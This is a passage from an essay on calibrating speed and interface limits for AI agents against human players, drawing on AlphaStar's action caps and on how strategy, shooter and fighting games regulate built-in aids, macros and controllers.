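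Earlier StarCraft programs provide better evidence for DeepMind's view. Irpan notes that they used thousands of actions per minute and were still nowhere near professional level, so speed alone was not enough. He was also impressed by how well AlphaStar judged when to advance and when to retreat, a skill that faster clicking does not provide.

The fourth game against MaNa supports the opposite conclusion. AlphaStar relied on Stalkers, a basic Protoss unit that can teleport short distances. MaNa built Immortals, which normally defeat Stalkers. The agent split its Stalkers into three groups, attacked from several directions and pulled them back at the right moments until the Immortals were gone. Irpan suggests that building so many Stalkers may only be a good strategy for a player with superhuman control. If so, AlphaStar's strategy cannot be credited separately from its speed, because the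 speed made the strategy good.

MaNa said that AlphaStar won because of its mechanics, meaning its control of units. Korzekwa more cautiously concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this is harder to prove than many critics assumed. That seems right. AlphaStar could not have beaten professionals without good judgement, but it probably also needed its fast, precise control to win the way it did.

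Irpan thinks viewers were angry for a slightly different reason. DeepMind had told them the agent stayed within human limits, and they took this to mean it would not do anything a human cannot. AlphaStar kept to its numerical caps but broke that "implicit contract". Irpan thinks people would have accepted an agent that used thousands of APM throughout, because nobody would have presented it as human-like.

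Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose criticism Boing Boing reported, suggested why the caps were loose. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, including the players' useless clicking, and DeepMind may have had to raise the limit so that this clicking did not use up the agent's actions. This is possible, but Pietikäinen was guessing about decisions inside DeepMind. Vinyals later said only that the team had probably set the cutoff a bit too high.

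Irpan suggested tightening the caps and adding a shorter window, perhaps one second. Applying the existing 600 APM limit to each second would allow ten actions in any one second, instead of 50.

### The tighter cap

DeepMind announced a new version of AlphaStar in October 2019, after testing it anonymously against people on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. DeepMind capped it at 22 non-duplicate actions per five seconds, less than half the earlier limit of 50. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals said that limits also applied over longer periods, to keep the average rate reasonable.

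The limit of 22 actions per five seconds let the agent take up to 264 per minute. According to a footnote in DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), one of these actions can combine a selection, an ability and a target, which the game may count as three actions. The game could therefore count 22 agent actions as 66, a rate of 792 actions per minute (APM). Each camera movement also used one of the agent's 22 actions, although the game does not count camera movements towards APM.

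The cap alone would have let AlphaStar take all 22 actions within a second, though the time it needed to process each step probably spread them out. The cap also did not count duplicate actions, and the agent's controls included an option to issue the same action several times. AlphaStar therefore seems to have had its own form of key repeat, which the cap did not restrict.

Vinyals and colleagues compare the agent's speed on Battle.net with that of human players. The table combines their figures for ordinary APM and effective APM. The 99.9% column gives the speed that each group exceeded in only one measurement in a thousand.

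| Race | Player | Average APM | Average effective APM | Effective APM, 99.9% | Effective APM, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

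With every race, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (APM) than people but had a slightly higher effective APM, which leaves out wasted actions, because people waste more of theirs. Whether the agent was slower than a human therefore depended on which actions the game counted.

AlphaStar's peaks were lower than people's by either measure, which Vinyals and colleagues cite as evidence that the limits were fair. But the human peaks are hard to interpret. The highest Zerg figure, 4,166 effective APM, is about 69 actions per second. Nobody can press keys that fast, but key repeat can easily produce that rate, and Zerg players often give the same order to many larvae at once. The human peaks therefore probably still included actions generated by equipment, even after the game had removed redundant ones.

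The figures also combine combat with other activity. Korzekwa looked at some Battle.net replays from players who believed they had faced AlphaStar, and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of them in combat. The check was quick and relied on players to identify the games, but it suggests that the new cap had removed the most obvious problem.

### View, delay and approval

The October agent played through a camera. It received full information only about the area on its screen and had to use actions to look elsewhere. In a test of agents trained only to imitate people, Vinyals and colleagues found that the camera reduced the win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 96% to 87%.

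The agent still differed from a human player. It could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, and it received some facts as data that a person has to remember or work out, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades. But its clicks were not perfectly precise. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he estimated they were accurate to about half the size of a medium unit.

AlphaStar's reaction time was the wait until its next look at the game plus about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It chose the length of each wait in advance, on average 370 milliseconds but sometimes several seconds. If an enemy appeared just before a planned look, the agent could respond in little more than 110 milliseconds, about half the time people need in the simplest reaction tests. If the enemy appeared just after a look, the agent might respond much later than an attentive person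 would. Its average reaction time could therefore look human even though many individual reactions were unusually fast or slow.

OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, had a more regular delay. Canaan and colleagues give it as 200 milliseconds, while Irpan reports that the team quoted 250 at a public showcase. One human player there chose Axe, a character who can jump next to opponents and force them to fight. Each time Axe jumped into range, OpenAI Five immediately disabled him with a spell. A person might manage that once, but Irpan would not expect anyone to do it consistently. OpenAI Five also did not have to move a camera, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, so it could not miss the jump by looking elsewhere.

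The professional player TLO approved AlphaStar's October limits. He said that the agent had excellent control but did not feel superhuman, and that with the camera it no longer noticed everything at once. He was well placed to judge because he had lost to the earlier version. But Vinyals and colleagues list him as an author of their paper and a consultant on the limits, so his approval was not independent. According to DeepMind, MaNa, whom the paper thanks for his advice, also said that the caps and camera made for compelling games.

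Under these conditions AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. Its best rating, 6,275 with Protoss, was slightly below the rating of about 6,335 that the team calculated for TLO. AlphaStar could therefore still play extremely well without the old bursts, which supports DeepMind's claim that it had learned real strategy. But the results are no reason to expect another 5–0 win over a leading professional. The tighter cap may not fully explain this, because the new agent also had to use a camera and play on several maps.

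### What a different cap would have changed

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the choice of cap mattered by training agents under seven limits. They used a simplified setup with one map, Protoss against Protoss and a fixed amount of training. Each agent played 11,000 games against a set of test agents to get an Elo rating, which measures strength from wins and losses. The scale starts from a program that never acts.

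| Cap, relative to the October limit | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

The agents became weaker under very tight caps, as one would expect, but also when the cap was loose or absent. The agent under the October limit rated 148 points higher than the one with no cap, which means it would win roughly two games in three between them.

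The team suggests that agents with more actions may spend their training perfecting their control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. TLO gave a similar account to Rock Paper Shotgun. He said play was "a little bit degenerate" before the limits, when one favoured unit and one perfectly executed attack often ended the game, and that strategies became more diverse soon after the team introduced the limits. The experiment used limited training and no human opponents, so it does not show that speed was useless to the agent that beat MaNa. An agent that trained for longer might have learned to benefit from extra actions.

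The result for the 50% cap is more useful to someone choosing a limit. That cap allowed about 11 actions per five seconds and reduced performance by only 4 points, a difference small enough to be chance. DeepMind could apparently have halved the speed limit without making the agent noticeably weaker, at least in this setup. When a developer is unsure how fast an unaided person is, a test like this can show whether setting the cap well below the disputed range would make the agent much weaker.

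## The aids built into strategy games

The people who played against AlphaStar had help from the game itself. StarCraft II lets a player command a hundred units with one order, and it sends new workers to mine without further instructions. These are *built-in aids*, meaning automation that an environment gives to every user. Because of them, even a person playing without other tools has some help. A limit could instead copy a person who uses only what the game gives every player.

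### Ordering ten buildings

How much that person can do depends on the game. StarCraft: Brood War (1998) and StarCraft II (2010) are similar in most ways, but StarCraft II gives the player more help. In Brood War, a player can select at most 12 units or one building at a time, and has to send each new worker to mine by hand. StarCraft II allows very large selections, lets players select several buildings together and puts new workers to work automatically. It also has *smart casting*, which Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)* explains means that when a player selects several units and orders a spell, only one of them casts it. In Brood War they all cast it, usually wasting most of the spells.

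To train one Marine, a basic soldier, at each of ten barracks in Brood War, a player clicks on a barracks, presses M, and repeats this nine times. That takes 20 inputs, plus moving the camera to the base and back. The player can instead give each barracks its own hotkey, a number key that recalls a saved selection. This removes the aiming but still takes 20 key presses, and it uses up all ten hotkeys. *Multiple Building Selection in Starcraft 2* (2008), a blog post from before the newer game's release, describes how players must choose between using their hotkeys on buildings, which leaves none for the army, and taking the time to jump back to the base.

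In StarCraft II, a player can assign all ten barracks to one hotkey. Pressing it once and then pressing M ten times takes 11 inputs, and the player can watch a battle throughout. The table compares this task with three others, counting each click, drag or key press as one input and leaving out camera movements.

| Task | Brood War | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Train a Marine at each of ten barracks | 20 | 11 |
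| Send 120 units to one place | 20 | 2 |
| Put ten new workers to work as they appear | 20 | 2, to set their destination once |
| Cast four spells with four units | 12 | 9 or fewer |

The difference in time can be larger than the difference in inputs. The ordinary volunteers in the pointing and tapping experiments would take about ten seconds to make ten aimed clicks, but only about two to make 11 key presses. A professional is much faster at both.

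Blizzard could easily have chosen a different number of inputs for giving orders to the barracks. In GameStar's *Starcraft 2*, an interview from before the release, the lead designer Dustin Browder described an early version in which one key press gave the same order to every selected building, so ten barracks would have needed only two inputs. In Shacknews' *StarCraft 2 Update*, the community manager Kevin Yu described another version, in which players had to press Tab to move from each building to the next. That takes 20 inputs for ten barracks, as many as in Brood War, though without any aiming. For n buildings, Browder's version needs 2 inputs, Yu's needs 2n, and the one Blizzard chose needs n + 1.

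Browder said Blizzard dropped the two-input version because it led players into bad decisions. It was good for making a thousand identical units but awkward for making a mixture. Thedeadhaji, one of five players who reviewed a 2008 test build in Team Liquid's *From the Banelings Lair*, thought the replacement was the most powerful version possible. A Zerg player could select every larva and type a string of letters to get exactly the mix they wanted. The extra inputs gave the player more control, so the number of inputs alone does not show how much an aid helps.

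### Whether the aids removed skill

According to a listener's notes in *Brood War designer Rob Pardo speaks at UCI*, Pardo, who was in charge of game design at Blizzard, said the company's designers argued for about a year over whether to keep the 12-unit selection limit. They recognised that the limit had created a skill of its own, but they chose unlimited selection because test players got frustrated when they tried to select their whole army and got only 12 units.

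The five reviewers from Team Liquid, a community site for StarCraft players, mostly thought the aids went too far. Kennigit, who called himself the worst Brood War player on the site's staff, won 47 of his 50 games. He felt that Brood War had a long gradient of skill that took years to climb, and that the new game had made it shallower. He blamed the combination of multiple building selection, automatic mining, long building queues and easy ways to send new units to the front, though he said that multiple building selection was not that bad on its own.

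Two of the reviewers had supported letting players select several buildings at once. Manifesto7 had liked that he could do what he had in mind despite his "110 apm hands" (apm means actions per minute). Chill had hoped that players with less to do at their bases would control two groups of flying units at once, which he thought would be incredible to watch. After playing the 2008 build, both decided that running a base had become too simple. Chill compared it to hockey with everyone on rocket skates, because the best players would have no way to stand out.

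These were informed opinions, but the reviewers had two days with an unfinished game, often against weak opponents. They were also still busy despite the aids. Rage, another of the five, estimated his speed at around 200 actions per minute (APM). Browder told GameStar that Blizzard had not studied whether the new game needed more clicks than the old one, since some features removed clicks and others added them.

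Browder defended the automation by saying that moving a worker to the minerals is the same every time and so "does not create an interesting choice". He was comfortable automating an action when the game could predict what the player wanted "nine out of ten times".

The same dispute returned in 2015, when Blizzard tested removing several repetitive economic tasks from Legacy of the Void, an expansion for StarCraft II. Kotaku Australia's *Blizzard Is Removing Macro Mechanics From StarCraft 2 And Fans Are Divided* reports both sides ("macro" is players' slang for managing the economy). Kevin "qxc" Riley, a veteran player, supported the change, arguing that the interesting part of production is deciding what to make and that players who cannot keep up with the repetitive work miss much of the game. A writer for Team Liquid replied that the repetitive work creates decisions too. A player who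 cannot do everything must choose between directing a fight and ordering a building, and that choice affects the whole strategy.

The Team Liquid writer is right that attention is a resource and that making players divide it tests a real skill, but this argument would justify almost any chore, even one designers added only to keep players busy. Browder's test is more useful because it separates carrying out a decision from making one. According to Kotaku Australia, Blizzard also tried automatic unit production internally and abandoned it. The game kept spending players' money, which took the decision about when to spend away from them and left them unable to save up for new bases.

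Chill's prediction has not held up well. David Kim, a senior designer on StarCraft II, said that top Korean professionals had told Blizzard "nearly unanimously" that the game was far too difficult to master, as Kotaku Australia reported in 2015. Kim was not a neutral source, because he was defending his own proposal. But he also pointed to a tournament in which two professionals shared control of each base and still made many visible mistakes. If the game is too hard for two experts to play perfectly together, it is still hard enough for one, even with the aids.

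The aids removed some skills, such as splitting workers efficiently among mineral patches. They also freed time that players spent on other things, so experts stayed busy. This matters for speed limits because an APM cap does not account for how much each action achieves. A StarCraft II player and a Brood War player might both act 250 times per minute, but 20 of those actions could move 120 units in Brood War and 1,200 in StarCraft II, if the player had that many.

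Blizzard kept the old selection limits in StarCraft: Remastered, an updated version of the original game, after consulting current and former professionals. In Team Liquid's *An interview with the devs of StarCraft*, the developers said they had made no changes to gameplay, though they did build in some popular add-ons, such as custom key bindings and an APM meter. Blizzard therefore supports one game with the old limits and another with the newer controls, so a standard player has quite different tools in each.

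### Games that automate more

Age of Empires II: Definitive Edition, a 2019 remake of a medieval strategy game, automates several routine jobs, such as replanting farms when they run out. In February 2020, an update added automatic scouting, which sends a player's starting scout to explore the map along the route a computer opponent would use. The player can take back control by giving the scout any order. The developers said that players would still understand an opponent's strategy better by scouting by hand, and that they meant the feature to help beginners.

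An aid like this helps the weakest players play better but doesn't help the strongest much. Some players still object. One contributor to *Remove auto-queue in the remaster*, a discussion on the game's forum, dislikes automatic replanting and prefers games that rarely change, such as Brood War, because players can keep refining their strategies.

Zero-K, a free strategy game, has units that do some of the fighting by themselves. According to its Steam store page, players can order units to keep their distance from an enemy, strafe, or zigzag to avoid bullets. In 2015 the developers added "overkill prevention", which stops units from wasting shots on a target that is already about to die. In 2021 they added "anti-bait", which helps units avoid wasting shots on poor targets.

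In Zero-K's *Cold Takes/3*, a developer describes the principle behind these aids as "Fight your opponent, not the UI" (user interface). If a player knows exactly what a unit should do, giving the order should be easy. Spreading units along a line might take ten clicks in another game, but a Zero-K player can draw the line with one. The developer says players use the clicks they save to control their units in more detail, rather than clicking ten times less. The same thing seems to have happened in StarCraft II.

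These aids also change which strategies work. If a game gained the line command, explosions that damage everything in an area would become much weaker, because players could spread their units out so easily. Zero-K's developers rejected a spy that looks like one of the enemy's own units because a powerful interface could expose it by trying to give orders to every apparently friendly unit and flagging any that did not obey. These examples count against a claim by Redmark, a player who replied to Falling in *Mechanics IS Strategy*, that Brood War's basic strategy would stay the same if players could put any number of units on a hotkey. Redmark may be right about that aid, but it is not safe to assume the same of aids in general.

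David Kim later directed Battle Aces, which automates the economy instead. PC Gamer's *Blizzard veteran David Kim's strategy comeback with Battle Aces is very personal* describes a preview in which workers formed by themselves and new bases appeared at the nearest available site. Zero-K's aids help players handle units, while those in Battle Aces help them run a base, so, as with macros and search, neither set is simply stronger.

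Beyond All Reason, another free strategy game, lets players extend the interface with their own scripts, called *widgets*. One widget highlights wreckage that players can recycle. Another automatically orders construction turrets to help build more turrets. The game's *Is BAR moddable?* explains that the developers sometimes build players' widgets into the base game.

The game has two rules for widgets that have not made that transition. Beyond All Reason's *Code of Conduct* requires that "Custom widgets used on public servers must be made publicly available". A player may therefore use an advantage that others have not installed, but may not keep it secret. Matches can also have stricter settings. PtaQ (2026), in *This Month in BAR*, announced an option that will "only disable widgets that issue orders to units", because the developers consider these widgets the most obvious source of unfair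 advantage. It is due to replace an older option that disables all custom widgets. Matches used the older option so often that players had less reason to write widgets, and the project was losing a way to attract new contributors.

The same February 2026 update gave everyone a new form of automatic control: transport aircraft assigned to a factory now pick up new units and carry them to their destination. Beyond All Reason's rules therefore allow some automated orders, and are strictest about those that only some players have. Warlord Zsinj had proposed a more complete solution in *widget*, a discussion of a script for arranging units on a forum for Spring, the engine on which Zero-K runs. Everyone in a match would have to have the same widgets installed, though they could switch them off.

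### The standard interface as a reference human

A person using only the game's built-in aids is an attractive reference for setting an agent's limits. Anyone can open the game and see what the aids are. Every player has them, so an opponent can't complain that the agent's limit assumes tools the opponent doesn't have. The developer also doesn't have to guess which scripts a typical player uses.

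Every player has these aids, but not every player uses them. Expert StarCraft II players nearly always save groups of units to hotkeys, while novices rarely do. A limit based on what the controls allow may therefore be much looser than one based on what ordinary players do with them. Players also use equipment that the game does not fully control. Key repeat reduces the ten-barracks task from 11 key presses to two, so the reference still needs a rule for keyboards.

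The same controls can also hinder some players more than others. *Selection limit and MBS alternative*, a forum post about Brood War, points out that the 12-unit limit hinders races whose armies consist of many small units more than it does other races. Blizzard tried a different limit for each race in an early version before settling on a single limit. Kim said in GosuGamers' *David Kim answers to pro player feedback* that StarCraft II's designers intentionally make different tasks difficult for different races. An agent's limit might therefore need to depend on the race it plays.

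A more serious weakness is that designers can change the aids at any time. The 2020 scouting feature arrived in a routine monthly update, and a later Age of Empires update extended the game's help with placing farms. A cap based on recordings made before such a change reflects what people could do with the older aids. The obvious remedy is to specify the version of the game, just as one would put a date on a list of standard office software.

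Many environments have no standard interface to refer to. The manager with the customer records could base the assistant's limit on the record form, since both clerks use it, but the software's supplier might add a button that corrects every matching record. The supplier has no reason to consider how a new button will affect a limit on an agent, whereas game designers consider how an aid will affect the contest between players.

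Even in a game, an agent might not use the same interface as the human it is compared with. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced a research environment for the game, describes a *raw* programming interface that identifies every unit by number and, as in AlphaStar's first matches, has no camera. A program can give orders to any units without selecting them first. The paper says this interface makes superhuman control possible and provides so much extra information that using it amounts to "cheating" in comparisons with people.

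Suppose seven damaged units are scattered across three parts of the map. To pull them all back, a person needs at least ten inputs: a click on each unit, two camera moves and the order itself. StarCraft II lets players select many units at once, but this barely helps, because dragging a box around the damaged units would also select the healthy ones nearby. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) notes that a program using the raw interface can choose any subset of units anywhere on the map, so it can order the retreat in one action. The agent in *TStarBot-X* (2020) could select up to 64 units in one step, and its developers had removed the camera restriction to make learning easier.

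An agent that uses the raw interface does not need the built-in aids. Smart casting is useless to a program that can order one particular unit to cast a spell. The program also avoids work that designers deliberately left for players, such as finding a unit on the screen before clicking on it. The 2017 paper compares the raw interface to an older one for Brood War, so the difference between 20 inputs and 11, which matters so much to people, would probably have little effect on an agent that used both interfaces.

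Developers can restore some of the limits that a raw interface removes. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study of agents that learn from recorded games, restricts them with a virtual camera, as DeepMind did with the October version of AlphaStar. It says the raw interface is designed to be as fair as possible, because the information it gives the agent is not significantly different from what a person gets. This answers part of the complaint, but one raw action can still replace up to three ordinary ones, as it could for AlphaStar.

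A simpler solution is to make the agent use the same controls as people. The StarCraft II research environment has two other interfaces that accept only commands available to a human player. An agent that uses one of them gets the built-in aids along with their drawbacks, and any change Blizzard makes to the controls affects people and the agent alike. The agent still needs a speed limit, because it can press M ten times far faster than a person can. The office equivalent is to make the assistant work through the record form. An assistant with direct access to the customer database doesn't need the supplier's new button, so removing the button wouldn't affect it.

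## Why games ban macros, and where they draw the line

Many players add their own automation to what a game provides, and publishers forbid much of it. The usual example is a macro, such as a program that replays someone's recorded clicks all night to cut down trees and store the wood. A simple macro may only move the cursor to a set position and click, as Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Botting* explains, while more advanced programs work directly on the game's software.

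The harm from macros often falls on other players. In World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, one person with software could control ten characters at once, strip an area of its herbs and ore, and corner the market for them. According to the *Rules of RuneScape*, Jagex's rules for another online role-playing game, people who sell a game's currency for real money often get it with macros.

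Publishers want to allow some conveniences, though. Most let players choose which key makes a character jump. They therefore need a test that separates permitted tools from forbidden ones.

### One input, one action

The simplest test is whether one key press sends the game only one action. Moving a command to a different key passes this test, but setting one key to play back ten clicks fails it.

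Jagex, which makes RuneScape, prohibits software or hardware that does things "that you should be doing yourself". This rule sets no numerical limit. Its more technical list, *Macro and client features not permitted*, covers software that moves the pointer or generates clicks or key presses, unless Jagex has approved the program.

Players have had to work out the details themselves. In Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Talk:Mouse keys* (2025), players discuss Mouse Keys, a Windows feature that lets people move the pointer and click with the number pad. One contributor concludes that players may use the version built into their operating system, and that Jagex objects to more than one click per human input. Holding two of the keys at once makes Windows click continuously, which the contributor thinks would clearly earn a ban. Another player reported a one-day ban after trying Mouse Keys for five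 minutes. When someone asked about playing with a game controller, Jagex's support staff declined to comment on specific devices and repeated the advice not to use anything doubtful.

Even a clear count can be ambiguous, as in World of Warcraft. Some players practise *multiboxing*, playing several characters at once, each on its own account and in its own copy of the game. Input broadcasting software sends every keystroke to all the copies, so one key press can make ten characters cast the same spell. On 3 November 2020, Blizzard announced that it would warn people who used this software, then suspend or close their accounts. In the statement, reproduced in Blizzard Watch's *Blizzard is changing their policies to make it harder to run multiple* (2020), Blizzard says that the software increasingly supported bots.

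In *Policy Update for Input Broadcasting Software*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, one player objected that multiboxers had followed the rule of "one keystroke per action" and that Blizzard's effort to stop cheaters had harmed them. Each character performed one action per keystroke, but a person controlling ten characters performed ten. Counting per person makes more sense here, because everyone else had to compete with one person who had the power of ten players.

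Blizzard's support article, quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *World Of Warcraft is cracking down on multiboxing abuse*, confirmed that people could still play several accounts. Someone with three keyboards could type three sets of commands, according to Blizzard Watch's *Blizzard is making multiboxing harder (again)* (2021). Players could also use the game's built-in command for making one character follow another. In May 2021, Blizzard's *Policy Update for Input Broadcasting* extended the ban on software that copies commands to hardware that does the same, and to anything else that would "automate or streamline multi-boxing in any way".

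The action game Path of Exile also restricts how a macro starts. The forum post *POE1-WASD-control with script legal* quotes the game's policy. The user must start each macro by hand, so a timer or a program that reads the screen may not start it. Each macro must also have one set function. A macro can therefore save a player some finger movements, but the player still has to watch the game and decide when to act.

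### Whether the tool replaces a core skill

In August 2024, Valve, the developer of the team shooting game Counter-Strike 2, banned a form of automation that a simple count does not clearly rule out. The dispute was about *counter-strafing*, a way to stop quickly before shooting.

A moving character shoots inaccurately. If a player holding D to move right just lets go, the character slides for a moment before stopping. To stop sooner, the player lets go of D, taps A (the key for moving left), releases it as the character comes to rest, and fires.

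The timing is difficult. If the player presses A before releasing D, the two keys cancel out and the character slides as if neither were down. If they press A late, the character slides until they do. If they hold A too long, the character starts moving left and the shot becomes inaccurate again.

Snap Tap, a feature of some Razer keyboards, solves the first problem. When the player presses A while holding D, the keyboard reports that D is no longer down, so only the newer key counts. This also helps with the second problem, because pressing A early no longer does any harm. A *null bind* does much the same with a short script that makes the A key send two commands, one to stop moving right and one to start moving left. The player still has to decide when to stop, release A in time, and aim.

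PC Gamer's *Valve says 'we've decided to draw a clear line'* describes counter-strafing with Snap Tap as trivially easy. Dust2.us' *CS2 8/19 Update* (2024) reports that the professional player Robin "ropz" Kool argued that the feature removes human error. Both descriptions are slightly overstated, since players can still release the A key or fire at the wrong time, but the keyboard does handle the hardest part of coordinating two fingers.

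Valve had previously tolerated such scripts. *Valve is cracking down on Snap Tap keyboards and more binds* (Valerie, 2024), a Steam forum post, reproduces the announcement in which Valve explained the change. Valve wrote that coordination and reaction time had always been key to mastering the game, and that it would no longer allow scripts or hardware to "circumvent these core skills". The rule applies to players suspected of "automating multiple player actions from a single game input".

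That wording combines a test of skill with a count, and the count alone could have allowed Snap Tap. Evo, a major fighting-game tournament, also bans controls that send several inputs at once, but its 2024 rules allow the Gafrobox, a controller that gives priority to the newest direction, as Snap Tap does. Evo reasons that a player who presses left, presses right while still holding left, and then releases right has given three inputs, and the game receives three in return: left, right and left again. Valve's rule fits Snap Tap only if the automatic release of D counts as an extra action. Because the two organisations count differently, Valve's ban depends on its view that players should coordinate their own fingers.

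To enforce the ban, Valve started detecting automated movement on its official servers and kicking suspected players from their matches. The game also started ignoring any key setting that combined two or more of 24 movement and attack commands, which stopped null binds from working. The keyboards were harder to police, because the game receives what look like ordinary key presses and Valve presumably has to recognise the feature from their timing. The ban did not initially cover FACEIT, an independent service for competitive matches, according to *Valve bans Snap Tap in new CS2 update* (2024).

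The same update disabled a popular script for *jump-throws*. A grenade thrown during a jump can reach places that an ordinary throw cannot, but it lands in the same spot each time only if the player times the throw precisely. Many players therefore used a script to jump and throw with one key. Valve said that players had come to accept these scripts because they allowed otherwise impossible plays.

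Valve replaced the script with a built-in aid. If a player jumps and quickly throws a grenade, the game now makes the throw reliable. The player needs two inputs, but no longer has to time them as precisely as the script did. Nearby opponents can also hear the grunt that confirms a jump-throw.

Dust2.us reports that many players welcomed the end of null binds but missed the jump scripts. In September, Valve said it had fixed a bug that made jump heights inconsistent. According to Dust2.us' *Valve claims to fix jump bug in most recent update*, this bug had become a much larger problem without the scripts. Some of the scripts had apparently been compensating for the bug.

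Dustin Browder's test for StarCraft II is whether the game can predict what the player wants. That test would favour stopping the player automatically in Counter-Strike, because a player who is about to shoot nearly always wants to stop moving. Valve instead treats stopping as a physical skill that players should have to learn. Whether a skill is "core" depends on what the game is supposed to test, and designers can reasonably disagree about that.

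### Matching a standard device

Fighting-game organisers often require other devices to behave like a standard controller. This matters most for *leverless* controllers, which replace the joystick with a button for each direction. These let a player press up and down at the same time, which is impossible with a single joystick.

In Street Fighter 6, pressing up and down together had no effect on a gamepad but counted as up on a leverless controller. TechRadar's *Why Capcom is cracking down on Hit Box like controllers* explains that this made charged moves faster. A player typically performs a charged move by holding one direction for a moment, then pressing the opposite direction with an attack.

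Capcom (2023), the game's publisher, ruled that when a player presses two opposite directions at once, a controller in its tournaments must send both or neither, so that the character does not move. Hit Box, which makes leverless controllers, agreed to comply but still defended its own standard of "Up + down = Up", according to Dot Esports.

Capcom's standard device is the DualSense, the controller that comes with the PlayStation 5. Players may customise a controller, but not beyond the mechanical capabilities of a DualSense unless they have a special physical reason. The controller may have at most eleven attack inputs and four digital direction inputs. Players may not use macros or rapid fire, but the game's own settings let them assign three punches to one button.

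The 2026 rules are similar but not identical. EVO Japan repeats Capcom's wording about up and down. The Esports World Cup's *Street Fighter 6 Rulebook* (2026) permits controllers that can send opposing directions if the player must press more than one button to do so. It bans macros except those in the game's settings. For 2XKO, a different fighting game, Riot Games' *2XKO Competitive Permitted Peripherals* requires that pressing left and right together count as neutral.

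Players of Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game from 2001, have gone much further. Its standard GameCube controller has an analog stick, which measures how far and in which direction the thumb pushes it. *Box controllers* replace the stick with buttons, and at least one is shaped to give better wrist support. An earlier proposal would have allowed only GameCube controllers. The five people who wrote it thought box controllers might solve some ergonomic problems and create others, according to Kotaku's *GameCube-Only Controller Rule In Smash Melee Competition Raises Eyebrows*.

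The Controller Ruleset Team's *Melee Controller Ruleset Proposal 2024* (2024) instead makes box controllers slower and less precise. The team found that pressing a button registers about 5 milliseconds sooner than a very fast stick movement, and releasing it is 9 to 10 milliseconds faster than letting the stick spring back.

These tiny differences can change which frame registers an input. Melee runs at 60 frames per second, so each frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If players press buttons at random moments within a frame, an input that arrives 5 milliseconds sooner lands in an earlier frame about 30% of the time (5/16.7).

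The proposal gives each advantage its own restriction:

| What buttons do better | Restriction on box controllers |
|---|---|
| Reach a direction almost instantly | A delay of 6 milliseconds for full movements straight or diagonally, and 12 for most others |
| Hit exactly the same stick position every time | For positions off the main axes, the exact position only 25% of the time and a neighbouring one otherwise |
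| Repeat a direction very quickly | Certain taps have no effect if repeated within 5.5 frames, or about 92 milliseconds |
| Reverse direction without releasing the first button | Left and right together count as neutral |

The second restriction imitates the imprecision of a thumb. A GameCube stick can register about 30,000 positions, and nobody can hit the same one reliably. The team considered larger random errors but found them impractical. It based the delays on very fast stick movements and tuned other timings to the fastest stick players it could find. The limits therefore copy an exceptionally quick person with a standard controller. Even so, the team thinks box controllers keep many advantages.

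It also proposed banning the original software of the Goomwave, a controller with an ordinary stick. One of its features detected when a player had tried and failed to dash out of a crouch, and sent the game a successful dash instead. The proposal lets software filter out electrical noise, but not "run ahead" of the stick by guessing what the player intended.

The team cannot enforce the rules, so each tournament organiser decides whether to adopt them. First Port Gaming requires box controllers to comply with a version updated in August 2025, and checks the controllers in every phase of its tournament. Kill Roy's *Event Rules* also apply the restrictions and ban Goomwaves.

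### Disability, detection and shared tools

Disabled players may need a device that does more than the standard one. The first version of the Melee proposal banned aids such as foot pedals, which could help many players with limited mobility. After requests, the team let organisers make exceptions. Capcom can also take a player's physical characteristics into account, and events such as Combo Breaker's *Street Fighter 6* tournament allow the game's accessibility settings during matches when the organiser considers them physically necessary.

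In *Melee Controller Ruleset Proposal*, a draft wiki article, The Other Jared reports that some people still think the Melee rules overlook certain degenerative conditions and make some controllers unworkable, but gives no specific cases. Leaving such cases to the organiser is reasonable at a tournament, where someone can look at both the player and the device. But players may have to ask again at each event, without knowing whether the organiser will agree.

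Valve's announcement makes no exception for disability, and online players who need one may have nobody to ask. Someone who cannot coordinate two fingers well might need Snap Tap just to play as well as an average person, but a detector would treat them like a player looking for an advantage. Their unaided speed is a poor baseline for setting limits, as it is for people who use screen readers.

Detection can also be unfair to people who follow the rules. It may mistake a permitted accessibility feature for a macro and miss a macro with realistic pauses. Jagex tells players it can catch cheats that sellers advertise as undetectable, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

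The Melee team offers a better remedy. Manufacturers must publish the parts of their software that affect the game, and the team wants a program to search recorded matches for inputs that a legal controller could not produce. This works best when organisers know which devices players are using. When they don't, making the game reject forbidden inputs, as Valve did with null binds, is more reliable than guessing afterwards who used a tool.

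Another objection is that organisers often permit a tool once everyone has it. Evo bans controllers wired so that one button presses three others, but it lets players set up the same shortcut in the game's menu. The player makes the same finger movement and gets the same three punches either way, so it seems odd to call only the wired button cheating.

Banning a macro while offering the same function as a menu option makes sense if the purpose is fairness between players, because everyone can use the option, but less sense if the purpose is to preserve the skill it replaces. Valve's decisions reflect both concerns, since it gave every player an easier jump-throw but not automatic counter-strafing.

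### Applying the tests to an agent

An agent presses no keys, though the software running it can send a game or website the same signals as a keyboard. Jagex's ban on software that generates clicks would therefore exclude an agent however slowly it played. A rule that limits agents without excluding them has to define "one input" differently. For the office assistant with a thousand records to correct, the main options would work like this:

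| What counts as one input and what it may produce | Work needed for 1,000 corrections | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| One key press or click by a person, for one action | The person makes every correction | Nothing by the agent itself |
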